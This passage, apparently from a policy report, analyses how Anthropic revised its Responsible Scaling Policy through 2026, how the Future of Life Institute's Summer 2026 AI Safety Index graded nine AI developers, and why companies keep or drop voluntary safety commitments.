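Anthropic's revisions are the easiest to follow because the company publishes each version with an explanation. In October 2024, Anthropic reported several lapses in the policy's first year. It had finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model. The company judged that the lapses posed minimal risk. It then extended the interval between tests from three months to six, saying that rushing made the tests worse. That reason is plausible, but the longer interval also made the rule easier to keep.

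Early versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy defined "AI Safety Levels", sets of safeguards that became stricter as models became more capable. Anthropic first activated the third level in May 2025. That month, it also narrowed the level's security standard, which no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders.

Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, was a much larger change. Anthropic had previously committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable, which implied it would pause if it could not build those safeguards in time. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) no longer includes this commitment. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Protection against theft by foreign governments is now only a recommendation,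 although Anthropic kept its existing safeguards.

Anthropic gave competition as its main reason, arguing that if it paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It also found that tests often could not settle whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them did not prove that the risk was high. The federal government had done little, and no single company could put some of the strongest safeguards in place. According to Williams and Freund, the old policy's threat of a pause also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had reached a threshold.

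Many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its commitments, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Some concluded that no AI company's safety promises were worth anything. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of the policy, had expected people to be upset. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if rivals did not make similar ones. Karnofsky also accepted that readers could easily have thought the company had bound itself.

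Williams and Freund found that the wording of the warning, which was in a footnote, had changed. The first version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version allowed this if a rival was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

Anthropic did not break the policy by changing it under the policy's own rules. But it had also signed the Seoul commitments, which contain no exception for competition. They let a company change how it meets them, but that is hard to read as permission to drop the promise to stop. Anthropic can reply that it may still choose to pause, as it made explicit in April 2026, though this is a weaker commitment than a requirement to pause.

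The new policy also starts from weaker safeguards. Anthropic used to start from strict ones that it could relax if rivals did not match them. Now it will strengthen its safeguards if its strongest rivals do or if it has a clear lead. If three evenly matched developers each promise to adopt strict safeguards once the other two have, none will start, even if all three are willing. Anthropic's promise to act when it is clearly ahead avoids this problem only if one developer has such a lead.

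Anthropic replaced the old commitment with a promise of regular reports on its models' risks and a public list of safety goals. It has met some of those goals. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that in October 2026, almost three months early, the company completed an automated system for finding ways around its safeguards against biological weapons. This is some evidence that non-binding goals can produce results, but Anthropic chose the goal and judged its own success.

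Later revisions have strengthened some commitments and weakened others. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to protect the company's public mission, the power to request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and approve the reviewers. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* had promised the full reports to all staff with regular clearance. Under the July 2026 version, at least 200 employees get the full reports and the rest get lightly redacted ones.

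In November Anthropic reached the threshold for AI that doubles the pace of AI progress. It stated this in a securities filing, based on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, according to Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*. The old policy would have required Anthropic to have the matching safeguards ready or pause. Now it must pursue its roadmap goals and obtain an outside review if it heavily redacts a risk report on such a model.

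Anthropic declared the threshold met before it thought any current model had clearly crossed it. This fits the argument that a company will admit sooner that it has reached a threshold if the admission does not force it to stop. But the admission then no longer triggers the strongest response.

### The Summer 2026 safety index

Other developers have also weakened their promises to pause. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta along with Anthropic, and notes that some of them made their promises depend on what competitors do. OpenAI made such a change in April 2025, ten months before Anthropic's rewrite.

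For the index, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, from testing to whistleblower protection. They used public information up to June 3, 2026, and answers from the five companies that returned a questionnaire. The institute averaged their grades. Anthropic came first with a C+, or 2.66 on a scale where an A is worth 4. OpenAI scored 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01. Meta received a D+, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each received a D-, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

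Mistral and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, both signed the Seoul commitments but still had not published a safety policy more than a year after the deadline.

The reviewers criticized the published policies for having few numerical thresholds, which left outsiders unable to tell what evidence would trigger stronger safeguards. They also noted that OpenAI's leaders could overrule its safety advisory group, that Google DeepMind had not made clear who could stop a release independently of its executives, and that Meta's policy gave its board no power over releases. They called xAI's thresholds "effectively non-binding" because nothing connected a breach to a decision about releasing the model.

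The Future of Life Institute is an advocacy group that in 2023 called for a pause in AI development, and its choice of indicators partly reflects its views. One indicator is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. A company can keep all its promises without signing that statement. Another is whether the company answered the institute's own questionnaire.

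Each reviewer decided how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute kept individual grades confidential. Readers therefore cannot tell whether a C means that all the reviewers thought a company mediocre or that some rated it highly and others rated it poorly. The institute also had to assume that companies' official reports were true.

The index measures how good a company's safety practices are, not whether the company kept its commitments. A company that promised little and kept those promises would still score badly. The index and the study of the 2023 commitments rank the same three companies highest, but both rely heavily on what companies publish, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it appears.

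### Weak text, no checking and changed incentives

Three explanations for poor compliance fit different promises.

| Promise | Clarity | Who could check? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study and reduce risks to society (2023) | Vague | Nobody, without first deciding what counted | Average score of 55% |
| Protect model weights (2023) | Partly clear | Mainly the company | Most companies showed nothing |
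| Reward outsiders who report flaws (2023) | Fairly clear | Anyone | Eight of 16 companies showed nothing |
| Publish a safety policy (2024) | Clear, with a deadline | Anyone | Ten of the first 16 had done so a month after the deadline |
| Pause if safeguards are not ready (Anthropic, 2023) | Fairly clear, with an exception | Outsiders, in part | Anthropic withdrew it in 2026 |

Vague wording is a poor explanation for the low scores. The vague commitment on risks to society scored higher than the more concrete one on reporting flaws, because almost any effort could count towards it. More precise wording could therefore lower companies' scores at first, even if their behaviour did not change.

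A lack of checking better explains the result for model weights, since outsiders cannot inspect a company's security. The White House created no system for monitoring the 2023 commitments, and companies were generous in assessing themselves. Meta claimed to have met the information-sharing commitment by publishing material about its models, but Wang and colleagues counted this only as public reporting. Salesforce cited a bug bounty programme without saying that it covered AI.

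But checking alone was not enough to make companies keep their commitments. METR published the names of those that had missed the Seoul deadline, and they still did not produce policies. There was no penalty for missing the target, as with the European carmakers' early promises. The index found that five developers published fuller policies as American and European legal deadlines approached. This suggests that consequences matter, although all five had already published policies voluntarily.

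Changed incentives best explain Anthropic's decision to drop its promise. Keeping it had become more of a competitive disadvantage as rivals advanced and federal regulation failed to arrive. An executive told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported. Clearer wording or more inspections would not have solved that problem, since the promise was clear enough for many readers to notice when it disappeared and the company announced the change itself. Rules that also bound Anthropic's rivals might have solved it.

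A company whose incentives changed is hard to distinguish from one that never meant to keep its promise, because both would follow the policy while it was easy and revise it before it became a burden. Anthropic spent money on safeguards that its policy required, which is evidence of sincerity, but it never reached the point where the policy would have forced it to stop.
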